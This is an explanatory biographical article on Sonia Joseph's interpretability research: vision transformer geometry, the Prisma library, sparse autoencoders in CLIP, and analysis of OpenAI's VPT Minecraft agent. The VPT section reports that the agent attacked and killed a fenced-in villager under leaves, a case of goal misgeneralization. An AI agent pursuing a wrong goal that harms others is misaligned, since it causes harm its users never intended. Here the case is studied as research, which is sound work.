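# Sonia Joseph: from neuroscience to the interpretability of vision and video models

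## Training in neuroscience and the move to machine learning, to 2023

Sonia Joseph is an AI researcher at Meta and a PhD candidate at McGill University and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. She studies how neural networks for images and video work internally, while most such research has concentrated on language models. Her main projects are a 2026 study of how video models represent physics and Prisma, an open-source library of interpretability tools for vision models. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) present Prisma as a remedy for the lack of such tools.

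Her field is mechanistic interpretability, which studies a trained neural network's internal computations to explain how they produce its outputs. The field exists because nobody writes the rules an image classifier uses to tell a cat from a dog. Instead, a training procedure adjusts millions of numerical weights until the answers come out right, and a person can inspect every weight and still not know how the classifier works. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* says the field could provide greater assurance about the behaviour of AI systems and insight into the nature of intelligence, but that many of these benefits will require better methods.

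This research analyzes activations, the numbers that units inside a network take on for a given input. A layer with 768 units turns each input into 768 numbers, which form a vector, or a point in a 768-dimensional space. A neuroscientist who records from 768 neurons while an animal looks at a picture gets similar data, though it is noisier and far harder to obtain, so much of the statistics used in one field also applies in the other.

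### How a vision transformer processes an image

Joseph works mostly on vision transformers (ViTs). Transformers are the networks behind today's language models, where they process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A ViT applies nearly the same machinery to pictures. According to *ViT Registers and Fractal ViT* (2026), the main difference is that a ViT's input tokens are small squares of pixels after a linear projection, while a language model has a learned vector for each word.

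Joseph (2024), in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes how the network turns an image into tokens. It first cuts the image into patches that do not overlap. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 32 × 32 pixel squares gives a seven-by-seven grid of 49 patches. Each patch holds 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), which a learned matrix converts into a shorter vector of, say, 768. The network then puts a learned vector called the CLS token (short for "class") at the start of the sequence, making 50 tokens. The CLS token corresponds to no part of the image and gathers information from all the patches as the computation goes on. The network also adds a vector to each patch to encode its position, because otherwise shuffling the patches would not change the classification.

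The 50 vectors pass through a stack of blocks, often twelve. Each block begins with attention, the step that moves information between tokens. The network computes three vectors for each token, a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score. A function called softmax turns each token's scores into weights that add up to one, and the token receives the weighted average of all the values. This lets the vector for a patch with an ear in it include information from a patch with whiskers. A small network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), then processes each token separately.

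Researchers often plot the attention weights as a map over the image. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* that such a map shows where the weight concentrates, but not whether the tokens exchange information about position, content, or both.

Attention and the MLP each add their output to a token's vector rather than overwriting it, and the running sum is the residual stream. The vector keeps the same number of entries throughout, so interpretability researchers can compare a token at the second block with the same token at the tenth. A final layer computes 1,000 scores from the CLS token alone, one for each category in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

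CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, does without the fixed list of categories. It pairs an image network, often a ViT, with a text network, and both map their inputs into one shared space. For each batch of captioned images, training raises the similarity between each image and its own caption and lowers the similarity between that image and the other captions. A user can then classify a photograph by checking which of several sentences lies nearest to it. *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, a 2025 study of such models, reports that the concepts in the shared space still divide largely into those for images and those for text, with links between them. Joseph has since said in a forum comment that a vision model such as DINO, which learns without language, may be freer of human bias than CLIP but harder for people to interpret.

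### Princeton, Janelia and Alexandria Labs

According to third-party profiles by Stackforce and me.sh, Joseph graduated from Princeton in 2019 with a thesis on how the human brain represents meaning, which she wrote in collaboration with the Princeton Neuroscience Institute. According to me.sh, the thesis dealt with language-processing models. According to Stackforce, she used multivariate regression and principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most.

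Studies of this type usually start with the vectors that a language model assigns to words. The researcher fits a regression that uses those vectors to predict brain activity in a person reading or hearing the same words, then tests it on words left out of the fit. If the predictions are accurate, the model's vectors and the brain's responses share some structure. This does not show that the brain computes meaning as the model does, because quite different mechanisms can group words in similar ways.

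She later worked as a research engineer in the neuroscientist Carsen Stringer's laboratory at Janelia Research Campus, a biology institute in Virginia. Janelia says the laboratory combines machine learning with large-scale imaging to study how circuits in the cortex represent what an animal senses. According to Stackforce, Joseph worked there in 2020–21, and her job was to build software for analysing receptive fields in the visual cortex of mice.

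A neuron's receptive field is the region of the visual scene, and the pattern of light and dark within it, that changes how much the neuron fires. Many neurons in the primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex, respond to an edge at one particular angle in one small part of the view. In cats and monkeys, neurons that respond to similar angles sit together in orderly maps. Rodents lack these maps. World Wide's *Receptive Fields* describes a "salt and pepper" pattern, in which adjacent neurons respond to completely different angles. Researchers therefore can't reliably infer a neuron's receptive field from its neighbours, and have to estimate the fields of thousands of cells one by one.

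They get the data from calcium imaging. When a neuron fires, calcium flows into it, and researchers can equip neurons with a protein that glows in response. A microscope films the glow through a window in the skull. Janelia describes an experiment from the Stringer and Pachitariu laboratories in which a mouse viewed up to 65,000 images of natural textures, such as leaves and rocks, while the microscope recorded at four depths at 30 Hz. The signal is indirect and fades more slowly than the firing that caused it. Software must first find the outline of each cell, subtract the background glow, and work out from the brightness when the cell was active.

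Only then does the estimate of the receptive field begin. With random black-and-white patterns as stimuli, a researcher can simply average all the patterns, each weighted by the neuron's response to it. Pixels with no influence cancel out and the receptive field remains. Natural images spoil this shortcut, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness and the average comes out smeared. A standard alternative is ridge regression. Put the images into a matrix X, one image per row, and the neuron's responses into a vector r. The estimate is then

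w = (XᵀX + kI)⁻¹ Xᵀr

where w has one weight per pixel, I is the identity matrix and k is a constant that keeps noise from producing wildly large weights. Arranged as a picture, w is the estimated receptive field, and its ability to predict responses to new images is the test of whether the estimate is any good. Some neurons fail this test for an interesting reason. They respond to an edge at a given angle wherever it falls within a small region, and no single set of pixel weights can describe that.

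Joseph also compared the mouse data with networks that compute optic flow, the movement of each part of a scene from one frame to the next. She returns to the similarity between video models and the brain's motion areas in her later work. A 2021 poster at COSYNE, a computational neuroscience conference, came from her time at Janelia. Du lists it in *Academic Activities* as "Invariant texture recognition in mouse visual cortex", by Fengtong Du, Joseph, Marius Pachitariu and Stringer. Invariance here means responding to a texture, such as leaves, regardless of which patch of it is in view, a property that photograph classifiers also need.

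Joseph was already interested in both fields. Lea Degen, who interviewed her for a podcast while Joseph was at Janelia, introduced her as a computational neuroscientist interested in intelligence "both in humans and machines", and they discussed bottlenecks in neuroscience and new research paradigms for AI. Outside research, Joseph co-founded Alexandria Labs, described on me.sh as an internet publishing house for books on web3, a term supporters use for online services that run on blockchains.

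### The information geometry of vision transformers

By 2023 Joseph was publishing on vision transformers with Blake Richards, who runs a laboratory at McGill and Mila and works on both brains and AI. In *On the Information Geometry of Vision Transformers*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, Joseph, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) treated a vision transformer's activations much as a neuroscientist might treat a large neural recording. They studied the shape of the whole cloud of activation vectors and how it changes from block to block, rather than what single units respond to.

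The measure, α, is calculated at one token position, such as the patch in the top left corner, in a given block of the network. Running many images through the network yields one vector per image at that position. The covariance matrix of these vectors records how their components vary together. Its eigenvectors are the independent directions of variation, and its eigenvalues, sorted from largest to smallest, give the variance along each direction. In many networks the eigenvalues fall off roughly as a power law, with the i-th eigenvalue proportional to i^(−α). On a plot with logarithmic axes this is a straight line, and α is how steeply it falls.

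As α increases, the variance shifts from being spread across many directions to being concentrated almost entirely in a few. Under an exact power law with 768 dimensions, the first direction would hold about 61% of the variance at α = 2, about 14% at α = 1, and less than 2% at α = 0.5. Researchers describe this as a difference in effective dimensionality, since at α = 2 the vectors nearly lie in a space of a few dimensions.

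Joseph and colleagues computed α for each token at each block in ViTs trained to classify objects. They found a characteristic trajectory, an "α signature", that indicates a move from lower to higher effective dimensionality. Grouping the tokens by signature showed that nearby image patches had similar trajectories.

Joseph and colleagues also measured the correlation between every pair of tokens at each block and averaged the results. A high average means that the tokens largely duplicate one another. The average was high at the start of the network, low in the middle blocks, and high again at the end. They concluded that the tokens are most expressive in the middle blocks, and proposed that engineers could use such measurements to decide where to prune or merge tokens to reduce the computation the network needs.

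Dimensionality can rise with depth even as the tokens become redundant near the end of the network, because α describes how a single token varies from image to image, while the correlation describes how much the tokens overlap. Late in the network, all 50 tokens could carry much the same information about a given photograph, and that information could still differ in many ways between photographs.

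Later work supports the U-shape. *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling* (2025) reports three phases in ViTs of several sizes: token similarity drops in the first two layers, stays low through the middle, and climbs in roughly the last three or four. The result for α is less consistent. Liu, Paquette and Sous, in *Evolution of the Spectral Dimension of Transformer Activations*, found that α gradually increases across a transformer's layers, which is usually interpreted as a fall in effective dimensionality. This disagreement with the 2023 paper may come from the choice of models or from what each group put into its covariance matrix, but it suggests that the 2023 signature does not hold for all transformers. The 2023 paper also did not follow networks as they learn, which *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-I* (2026) does by tracking the covariance spectra of a small ViT over 100 passes through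 its training images.

Joseph and colleagues say they measure "quality", but it is unclear how much a spectrum can show about it. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (2026) questions a related measure, effective rank, because it counts every direction of high variance, including those that don't help distinguish classes. The same concern applies to α. A network could spread its variance over hundreds of directions that encode lighting and background, and the spectrum alone would not show this.

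Given her history, Joseph may have brought the measure with her from neuroscience, where it has a precedent. *Why all roads don't lead to Rome* (2025) recounts that Stringer and colleagues found in 2019 that the covariance spectrum of neural activity in the mouse's primary visual cortex follows a power law with α close to 1. Such a code uses many dimensions but remains smooth, so small changes in the image cause only small changes in the response. Joseph joined Stringer's laboratory in 2020.

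The paper's abstract, however, attributes its tools to information geometry and does not mention the brain. The 2026 comparison of representation quality metrics credits the use of α as a quality score for neural networks to 2022 work by Agrawal and others. Kumar Krishna Agrawal is the second author of Joseph's paper, so she may well have learned of the measure through her co-authors. The workshop where the paper appeared, *NeurReps*, did have a connection to neuroscience. Its starting point was the finding that circuits in the brain mirror the geometry of what they represent, as in the neurons that track which way a fly is heading.

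## The PhD at Mila and the Prisma library, 2023–2024

Joseph began her PhD in September 2023, according to Stackforce, after a two-year master's degree in computer science at McGill. Her supervisor was Blake Richards, her coauthor on the information geometry paper, which described the overall shape of a network's activations. In her next projects, she studied what individual parts of a network do, which researchers usually test by changing a part and seeing what happens to the output.

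### Inside a Minecraft-playing agent

The first network she analyzed this way was VPT (Video PreTraining), an OpenAI agent that plays the video game Minecraft from images of the screen. Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues chose it in *Interpretability in Action* (2024) because it was one of the largest agents that outsiders could download and study. VPT has 250 million parameters. OpenAI first trained it on 70,000 hours of video of people playing. It then learned by trial and error, over more than 230,000 hours of game time, to obtain a diamond pickaxe. It gets an iron pickaxe in about 80% of episodes, diamonds in 20% and the diamond pickaxe in 2%.

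VPT contains a transformer that attends to past frames of the game instead of patches of one image. It has four attention layers with 16 heads each. Heads are copies of the attention step that run in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. Researchers number layers and heads from zero, so head 0.9 is head 9 in the first layer.

In *Mining the Diamond Miner*, a 2023 NeurIPS workshop paper, Joseph, Zholus and colleagues looked for the parts of VPT responsible for mining diamonds and for the steps leading up to it. They replaced each head's output in turn with its average value (mean ablation) and measured how far this shifted the agent's score for attacking relative to its score for other actions. (In Minecraft, a player attacks a tree to chop it.) Head 0.9 stood out, but when they removed it, the agent did its tasks about as well as before.

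A simple calculation shows how both results can hold. If attacking is treated as a yes-or-no choice, a probability of 99.99%, which is typical when VPT stands in front of a tree, corresponds to a score of about 9.2 in favour of attacking. If ablation lowers that score by 2, the probability is still above 99.9%, but the same reduction would lower a probability of 50% to 12%.

The 2024 follow-up supports this explanation. Karolis Jucys led it and ran most of the experiments. Joseph advised, helped with the writing and, with Artem Zholus and Mohammad Reza Samsami, supplied the initial code for the ablations. Jucys and colleagues recorded a 300-frame episode and replayed it to the agent. At every frame, they zeroed each of the attention heads' 8,192 output values, one at a time. Head 0.9 again had the largest effect in its layer at the frame they show. But across the episode, these changes had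 an effect only when the agent was uncertain, not when the probability of attack was close to 0% or 100%.

They say the pattern is more than an artefact of converting scores to probabilities, because it looks almost the same with log probabilities. That check is only half convincing, because log probabilities reveal changes near 0% but flatten out near 100%, as ordinary probabilities do. The raw score difference, which the 2023 paper used, would be the better measure near 100%.

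In the follow-up, Jucys and colleagues also examined how the agent keeps its place in a task that takes three to ten minutes when its attention reaches back only 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds. Most of the attention weight falls on the last three or four frames and on a few earlier key frames, such as when a block breaks or a message about a new pickaxe appears. The agent could be using these key frames to track which stage it has reached, though Jucys and colleagues call this speculative. When they reset the agent's memory at every step, it barely managed to chop one log and never crafted anything.

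Some heads had unusual attention patterns. Head 1.2 attended to every fourth frame, even when the researchers showed the agent the same image 1,000 times, so the rhythm must come from the network rather than the images. The network may have learned it during training from the agent's attack, in which the arm swings in a four-frame loop.

The best-known result came from testing whether VPT recognised trees partly by their surroundings, as Jucys and colleagues suspected. They looked for villagers in brown clothes who happened to be standing under leaves. The agent sometimes attacked these villagers but stopped when they ran off. The researchers then fenced a villager in with invisible blocks and put leaves and logs overhead. In roughly 30% of episodes, the agent punched the villager to death, which takes about 20 punches.

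They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in an unfamiliar situation. The label is debatable, because if the agent mistakes the villager for a tree trunk, its goal is still to collect wood and only its recognition of trees has failed. As a fix, they tried blocking any attack unless the agent was at least 99% certain of it. The agent then left the villager alone, chopped a tree and made a wooden pickaxe, but got stuck trying to dig through grass.

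It is unclear how much of this carries over to other agents, because Jucys and colleagues studied one trained copy of one agent, which they compare to a biology laboratory with a single rat. However, in a brief test they also got STEVE-1, a related agent that follows written instructions, to chop village houses. Behaviour in a single episode is also a poor guide, because VPT picks its actions at random from the probabilities it computes. On the first try, an agent with enough wood for a crafting table picked up the logs, dropped them and went looking for trees. It took more than 500 further episodes to see that again.

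### MATS and the design of Prisma

From January to March 2024, according to Stackforce, Joseph took part in MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. Her mentor was Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports an intake of 63 scholars from 429 applicants. Nanda's group also had to complete a month of remote training that ended in a research sprint, and the results helped decide who could stay on.

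Joseph used the term to build Prisma, though she had probably started before she arrived, since her website lists the code under 2023. The other core contributors were Praneet Suresh, Rob Graham and Yash Vadi. The library was modelled on TransformerLens, a package Nanda created that many researchers use to study language models.

Both packages make it easier for interpretability researchers to keep a network's intermediate results, and often to alter one and let the computation continue. When a network processes an image, the software normally discards each result once the next step has used it. PyTorch, the software in which most researchers build networks, lets them attach a function called a hook to a component, and the function runs whenever the computation reaches that component. But these hooks attach to whole modules, and the values researchers need are often computed inside one, as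 attention weights are. Different models also give the same component different names.

TransformerLens handles this by loading every language model into one common architecture with a named hook point at each step. In its *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, a single command runs a sentence through GPT-2 and returns the output and a cache of the internal activations. Prisma's equivalent for vision is HookedViT. Joseph and colleagues explain that it follows TransformerLens's naming, so people who know the language tools will find it familiar. For a 12-block ViT with 50 tokens of 768 numbers each, the residual stream after every block alone amounts to about 460,000 numbers per image.

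When the computation reaches a hook, the hook can copy the activation for the researcher to analyse, which leaves the network's output unchanged, or replace it, so that the rest of the network computes with the new value. Replacing the activation with zero or its average is an ablation of the kind used on VPT. Replacing it with the value from another run of the network is called activation patching.

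The first public version of Prisma was small. It supported ordinary ViTs, a compact CLIP called TinyCLIP, a video transformer, and nine tiny ViTs of one to four layers that Vadi and Suresh had trained as simple test cases. An early roadmap lists much unfinished work, including support for full-sized CLIP models, most of the documentation, and any testing of the methods on the video transformer.

By the time of the 2025 paper, Prisma covered more than 75 image and video models and included more than 80 trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, many of which match recognisable concepts. In March 2024, Joseph had listed applying SAEs to vision transformers as an open problem. Training an SAE takes many activations and a lot of computing time, so a ready-made collection spares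 other groups that work. The SAEs behaved differently on images than on text.

### Reading a prediction from every patch

Joseph announced the library on 13 March 2024 in a forum post, *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, which she wrote with Nanda. The post introduces the tools, presents early results, and gives a long list of problems for newcomers.

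One of her favourite results uses the logit lens, a technique from language research. A ViT normally classifies an image from its CLS token alone. The final layer computes

s = Wx + b

where x is the CLS token's vector, W is a learned matrix with one row for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, b is a list of offsets and s holds the 1,000 scores. Nothing in the mathematics requires x to be the CLS token. The patch vectors have the same length, so Joseph put each of them through the same formula, without any further training, and drew an emoji for the winning category on top of each patch.

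The test photograph showed a cat sitting in a toilet. The emojis labeled patches on the cat as cat and patches on the toilet as toilet, forming a rough map of the objects. Computer vision researchers call this segmentation and usually train networks specifically for it, but this network had learned only to give one label per image. Joseph's 2023 paper had found that tokens become highly correlated in the last blocks, but evidently they still differ enough to distinguish the two objects.

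It is less clear why this works. The CLS token collects its information from the patches, and all the tokens pass through the same blocks, so the patches may come to encode their contents along much the same directions that the final layer reads from the CLS token. Joseph points out that Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt had recently obtained segmentation maps from CLIP with a different method and had measured them against earlier methods. Her post shows results for a few images but doesn't include such a measurement.

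The lens can also produce predictions at earlier depths, skipping the later blocks. Just before block 9 (of blocks numbered 0 to 11), the top prediction for the cat was a dog. By block 10, it had changed to a cat. Predictions from earlier layers were poor, which surprised one reader of the post, and Joseph replied that it had surprised her too. Earlier layers may use different directions from those the final layer uses, in which case a wrong emoji is weak evidence about what a layer contains. She warned that the plots might be misleading and suggested the tuned lens, which trains a separate translation for each block.

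The network must assign everything to one of only 1,000 categories, which causes further errors. The lens labelled the middle of a green apple a bagel. It also labelled some children "abaya", a type of robe, and Joseph thought this label might reflect their ethnicity.

### The head that decides between a cat and a dog

In the second demonstration, Joseph changed the network's answer for an image of a tabby cat and a Border Collie, which it had classified as a tabby cat. She used activation patching to look for the smallest change that would turn the answer into "Border Collie", and found that patching one attention head, head 4 in layer 11 (the last block), was enough.

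She replaced only this head's contribution to the CLS token, which is 64 numbers in a common design with 12 heads and 768-number vectors. The attention map showed this head collecting information from patches with the cat's ears and face. This fits the result, because the head normally supplies evidence for the cat, and without that evidence "dog" scores higher than "cat".

Joseph took this as a demonstration that patching can control a model's prediction through specific heads. It is a neat example, but the result is easier to get than it sounds, for two reasons. The head is in the last block, so its output goes almost straight into the classification, and other parts of the network have little chance to compensate. Also, when a picture contains both animals, their scores may be close, and changes to VPT also had an effect when scores were close. Showing that the head controls whether the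 model predicts a cat or a dog in general would require repeating the test on many images. Joseph listed this among her open problems, along with finding the rest of the circuit.

### How vision differs from language

Joseph answered "yes and no" to the question of whether interpreting vision models is really different from interpreting language models. The architecture is nearly the same and many methods carry over, but some of the assumptions behind those methods fail.

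In a language model, each word can draw only on the words before it, so researchers know which way information travels, whereas in a ViT every patch can draw on every other patch. Induction heads, one of the field's best-known discoveries, rely on word order. They find an earlier occurrence of the current word and promote whatever came next. Image patches have no such order, and Joseph left open whether vision models have anything similar.

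ViT classifiers also differ from language models in their output. A language model predicts the next word at every position, and researchers can study each prediction. But a ViT classifier gives one answer for the whole image through the CLS token, so researchers have to work out how information from dozens of patches reaches that token.

Joseph's third reason is that images have no fixed vocabulary. A language model has a list of perhaps 50,000 tokens, so a researcher can translate an internal vector into the tokens it makes most likely. A yellow patch on a goldfinch could stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal", and the image doesn't determine which. The emoji lens avoids this problem by using ImageNet's categories, which is also why it labels part of an apple as a bagel.

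Halving the patch width from 32 pixels to 16 increases the number of tokens from 50 to 197 and makes each attention map about 15 times larger. Prisma's interactive viewer could not comfortably display maps of that size.

### The argument over whether it matters

AI companies were releasing systems that handle images and video as well as text, such as Sora, Gemini and Claude 3, and Joseph expected any artificial general intelligence to have these abilities. She therefore considered it "crucial for safety and alignment" to develop interpretability beyond language.

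The first serious objection in the comments was to the word "crucial". The commenter thought studying different kinds of model was a reasonable way to spread bets, but found it odd to call this crucial when mechanistic interpretability had not yet done anything useful in any domain. They compared it to fusion power. Fusion plants will eventually have to be built in many countries, but nobody would conclude that fusion researchers must urgently look beyond the United States, because the hard part is getting any plant to work.

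Others had made the underlying complaint before. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an earlier forum debate, one participant argued that current work was far from useful and explained little about how models perform so well, but allowed that a young field could improve. Under Joseph's post, another commenter defended the field by saying that its purpose is to explain models, citing in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. In two replies, commenters disputed that anyone had explained it. In a further reply, a commenter asked for evidence that the methods accomplish some specific task better than existing ones, at least in a test setting, and said that mechanistic interpretability almost never achieves this.

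Joseph said that she mostly agreed with the criticism about emphasis and that it might change how she presented the project. She didn't withdraw her view that the work was worth doing, and the objector had never denied that it was.

Another commenter gave a better argument for studying image models than the post had. Some insights may apply to all networks but be easier to discover in images. Image models are much smaller than language models that do comparably impressive things, so there is less to explain. Researchers can also tell more easily what they should output. An autoencoder, which compresses an image and then reconstructs it, should return the original image, but nobody knows the ideal probability for every possible next word in a sentence. If this is right, it partly answers the fusion analogy, since a researcher who wants to prove that a technology works should start wherever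 that is easiest. But the commenter mainly meant models that generate or reconstruct images, and at that point Prisma was mostly for classifiers and CLIP.

The same commenter suspected that language makes researchers complacent. They look inside a language model for concepts that already have names, and treat whatever doesn't fit as a failure of the method or a quirk of the model. Much of these models' ability may come from useful concepts that people have never named. This is harder to ignore with images, because people recognise far more structure in a picture than they have words for.

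Joseph went further and suggested that language may be a special case, related to other kinds of data roughly as ordinary algebra is to abstract algebra. Interpretability researchers tend to assume instead that other kinds of data are an extension of language. People have already divided the world into convenient pieces before they put it into words, so a model of language starts out partly interpreted. Future systems might take in data that people have no words for, much as bees see ultraviolet light and turtles sense magnetic fields.

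She called these ideas intuitions that she had yet to formalise, and they are hard to test in that form. The logit lens offers a little evidence for them. It depends on a list of words, and Joseph had to import one from elsewhere to use it on images and put up with the mistakes, so at least one standard tool relies on a convenience of language. This doesn't show that tools built for images would be any better at making AI systems safe, which was the objector's concern.

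Since then, the field has moved some way towards the objector's view. Neel Nanda, Joseph's former mentor, has become more pessimistic about ambitious mechanistic interpretability since mid-2024 and more hopeful about practical uses such as monitoring, according to his MATS profile. Kantamneni, Engels, Nanda and colleagues wrote that there was too little evidence that SAEs interpret language models correctly, and proposed judging them by whether they beat existing methods on practical tasks. The comment thread had asked for a similar test. One of Joseph's later results passes it on a narrow problem. According to the abstract on her Mila page, switching off selected SAE features in CLIP gave the best defence to date against typographic attacks, in which misleading text in a picture causes the model to misclassify it.

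## Joining Meta and the work on sparse autoencoders, 2024–2026

Joseph returned to MATS in summer 2024, this time in Berkeley. According to Stackforce, she spent June to August studying sparse autoencoders for vision models with Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher then at Apollo Research. In September she joined FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research lab, as a visiting researcher while continuing her PhD. According to a speaker biography in Manifund's *the first workshop on mechanistic interpretability for vision*, she was on the JEPA team, which works on video models, with Mike Rabbat as co-supervisor.

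She had argued about the move with others in her MATS cohort, and she left her reasons for another post. Joseph (2024) compared the two research communities in *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability*. She wrote that SAE research had more or less begun on AI safety forums, while most people at FAIR barely knew mechanistic interpretability. FAIR had its own tradition of interpretability, deep expertise in images and video, and a well-known dislike of research on language models. Joseph largely shared FAIR's view that the field gave language too much priority.

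The communities also had different methods. Vision researchers often label parts of CLIP's image network by finding the text vectors in CLIP's shared space that best match a component's output. Researchers working on the interpretability of language models rarely used this technique. It fails on a model such as DINOv2, which was trained without text, unless a researcher first trains a small network to map DINOv2's vectors into CLIP's space, which introduces CLIP's biases. Joseph wanted to combine the traditions, using text to label components, SAEs to separate concepts, and ablations to test whether a labelled component affects the output.

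### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes one activation vector x, such as the 768 numbers for one image patch at one layer, and rewrites it in two steps. The encoder calculates how strongly each feature is present:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

Here W is a learned matrix with one row per feature, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the features that remain:

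x̂ = b + f₁n₁ + f₂n₂ + f₃n₃ + …

Each nⱼ is a learned direction of length one. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises total feature activity, which pushes most features to zero. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose a layer has only two units and an SAE has three features, whose directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The offsets are zero, and the rows of W are the same three directions. For x = (1.2, 1.6), the encoder gives 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. Adding up all three directions, weighted by these values, would produce (2.4, 3.2), which is twice x. A "Top-K" SAE solves this by keeping only the K largest values. With K = 1, it keeps the third feature and recovers x, since 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6).

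An SAE without that cut-off has to learn from the loss to use few features. If λ is 0.1, the penalty for describing x with the first two features is 0.1 × 2.8 = 0.28, and the penalty for describing it with the third alone is 0.20, so using the third gives a lower loss. But lowering the third feature's value from 2.0 to 1.95 reduces the loss slightly further, to 0.1975, so this kind of SAE tends to understate the values of the features it finds.

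In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds on every layer of a CLIP model that represents each token with 768 numbers. Their SAEs had 49,152 features, 64 for each of those numbers. They trained most of the SAEs on ImageNet and some on the datasets used for particular tests.

### Her doubts about features

The usual argument for SAEs starts from superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons and therefore has to overlap them. Each neuron then takes part in several unrelated features, so its activation is ambiguous unless a researcher also looks at the other neurons. An SAE is supposed to separate the features.

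Joseph was not convinced that superposition was the right picture. She suspected that researchers often confused it with mixed selectivity, a neuroscience term for neurons that respond to more than one variable. She was interested in neurons whose meaning depends on how strongly they fire, such as a "politics neuron" in CLIP that represents Trump at some activation values and LGBTQ themes at others. Suppose a neuron's activation reaches 10 for dogs and 4 for cars. A researcher who looks only at the images that activate it most will call it a dog neuron. If an SAE later yields separate features for dogs and cars, the researcher may conclude that it has undone superposition, even though the neuron's activation level already distinguished the two. The post covers this in only a few lines, and a reader asked her to explain it.

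She also thought it was an open question whether neurons or SAE features were the better unit of analysis. She gave the example of a feature in a small CLIP model that responded to pies. The feature might help the model recognise a pie or might only correlate with the recognition, and researchers could find out only by intervening on it. She asked for a benchmark of how well neurons and features can steer a model.

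Her last complaint was that the field had no gold standard. Claims about which layers are easier to interpret, or how interpretability changes with model size, were often "folklore". Automatic labelling did not help much. When she and Noah MacCallum showed GPT-4o a set of images with the active regions highlighted, it named birds, a rabbit's face and a dog's body, but the correct answer was tree branches in the background. A reader got a much better answer from Claude 3.5 on the same images. Judging either model still required someone who knew the correct answer, so Joseph was planning a dataset of human labels with a company called Pareto.

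### More active features than in language

The vision SAEs used surprisingly many features at once. Joseph and colleagues report in the Prisma paper that an SAE for GPT-2 Small, a language model, activates between 12 and 74 features per token, while their CLIP SAEs activated about 500 or more per patch with similar reconstruction quality. They call this lower sparsity, meaning that fewer features are zero. In the steering paper, patches near the centre of the image had more active features than those at the edge. The CLS token had few active features in the early layers and many from about the seventh layer onwards.

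These counts depend partly on the penalty λ. For the output of the MLP in CLIP's first block, the steering paper's SAEs explained 89% of the variance with 57 active features. With a penalty ten times weaker, they explained 99% with 598. Five blocks later, 368 features explained only 77%. The penalty therefore accounts for some of the gap between images and text, but probably not all of it.

Joseph and colleagues offer several explanations. Images may contain more information than text, or training methods from language research may suit them poorly. Patches and the CLS token also serve different purposes and may need different numbers of features. The most quantitative explanation is that each patch has to represent more, since CLIP divides an image into about 50 patches while GPT-2 can read 1,024 tokens, roughly 20 times as many. Dividing 500 by 20 gives 25, well within GPT-2's range. This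 is suggestive, but 1,024 is only GPT-2's maximum input length, and a different limit would have given a different answer.

The second finding was that replacing a model's original activations with an SAE's reconstructions lowered the model's loss in some layers of CLIP and DINO. This is surprising because the reconstructions are imperfect and should make the model worse. The effect grew with depth for SAEs that kept 64 features of the CLS token, and in the last layer the loss fell from 6.7622 to 6.7578. Joseph and colleagues suggest that the SAE removes noise by keeping the common patterns and dropping a remainder that was not helping the model.

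The improvement is tiny, though the scale makes it hard to judge. Guessing evenly among ImageNet's 1,000 categories gives a loss of 6.908, so by this measure the original model is barely better than chance, presumably because the calculation omits the factor by which CLIP normally multiplies its similarity scores. The reduction is about 3% of the gap between the original model's loss and the loss from guessing. It also isn't evidence that reconstructions improve accuracy in general. When Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) tested another of the Prisma SAEs on the CLS token in the same layer in *Sparse CLIP*, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.8% to 67.5%.

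### Measuring what a feature can steer

The steering paper contains the benchmark that Joseph had asked for. Joseph and colleagues gave CLIP a vocabulary of 5,000 words and turned its similarity scores for an image into a probability for each word. They then set one feature to a chosen strength in every patch, let the rest of the network run, and compared the new probabilities with the old. The steerability of a feature is the squared change, added up over the words and averaged over the images:

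S = average over images of Σ (p′ − p)²

where p and p′ are a word's probability before and after steering. If the original probabilities are all small and steering divides everything equally among n words, S is about 1/n. A feature that sends all the probability to one word scores close to 1, and one that spreads it over a hundred words scores 0.01. They counted a feature as steerable if S exceeded 0.10, which corresponds to about ten words or fewer.

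Of 12,000 features sampled from the last layer, 1,322 (11%) passed. Around 100 of them steered "perfectly", including one that moved nearly all the probability to "dragon". According to the paper, 10–15% of features in the deeper layers usually pass, and the share of neurons is similar.

Features and neurons differed in how many concepts they gave access to. Joseph and colleagues sampled a quarter of the neurons and a quarter of the features in the last layer. The neurons gave access to about 50 of the 5,000 words and the features to about 550. This elevenfold difference is the paper's main argument for features over neurons, but it is weaker than it looks, because the sample had 192 neurons and about 12,300 features, 64 times as many. Per unit, the neurons gave access to more words. A researcher who wants to control a particular concept will still prefer the SAE, because there are only 768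 neurons to choose from. But the comparison doesn't show that the SAE's directions are better than the same number of directions chosen some other way.

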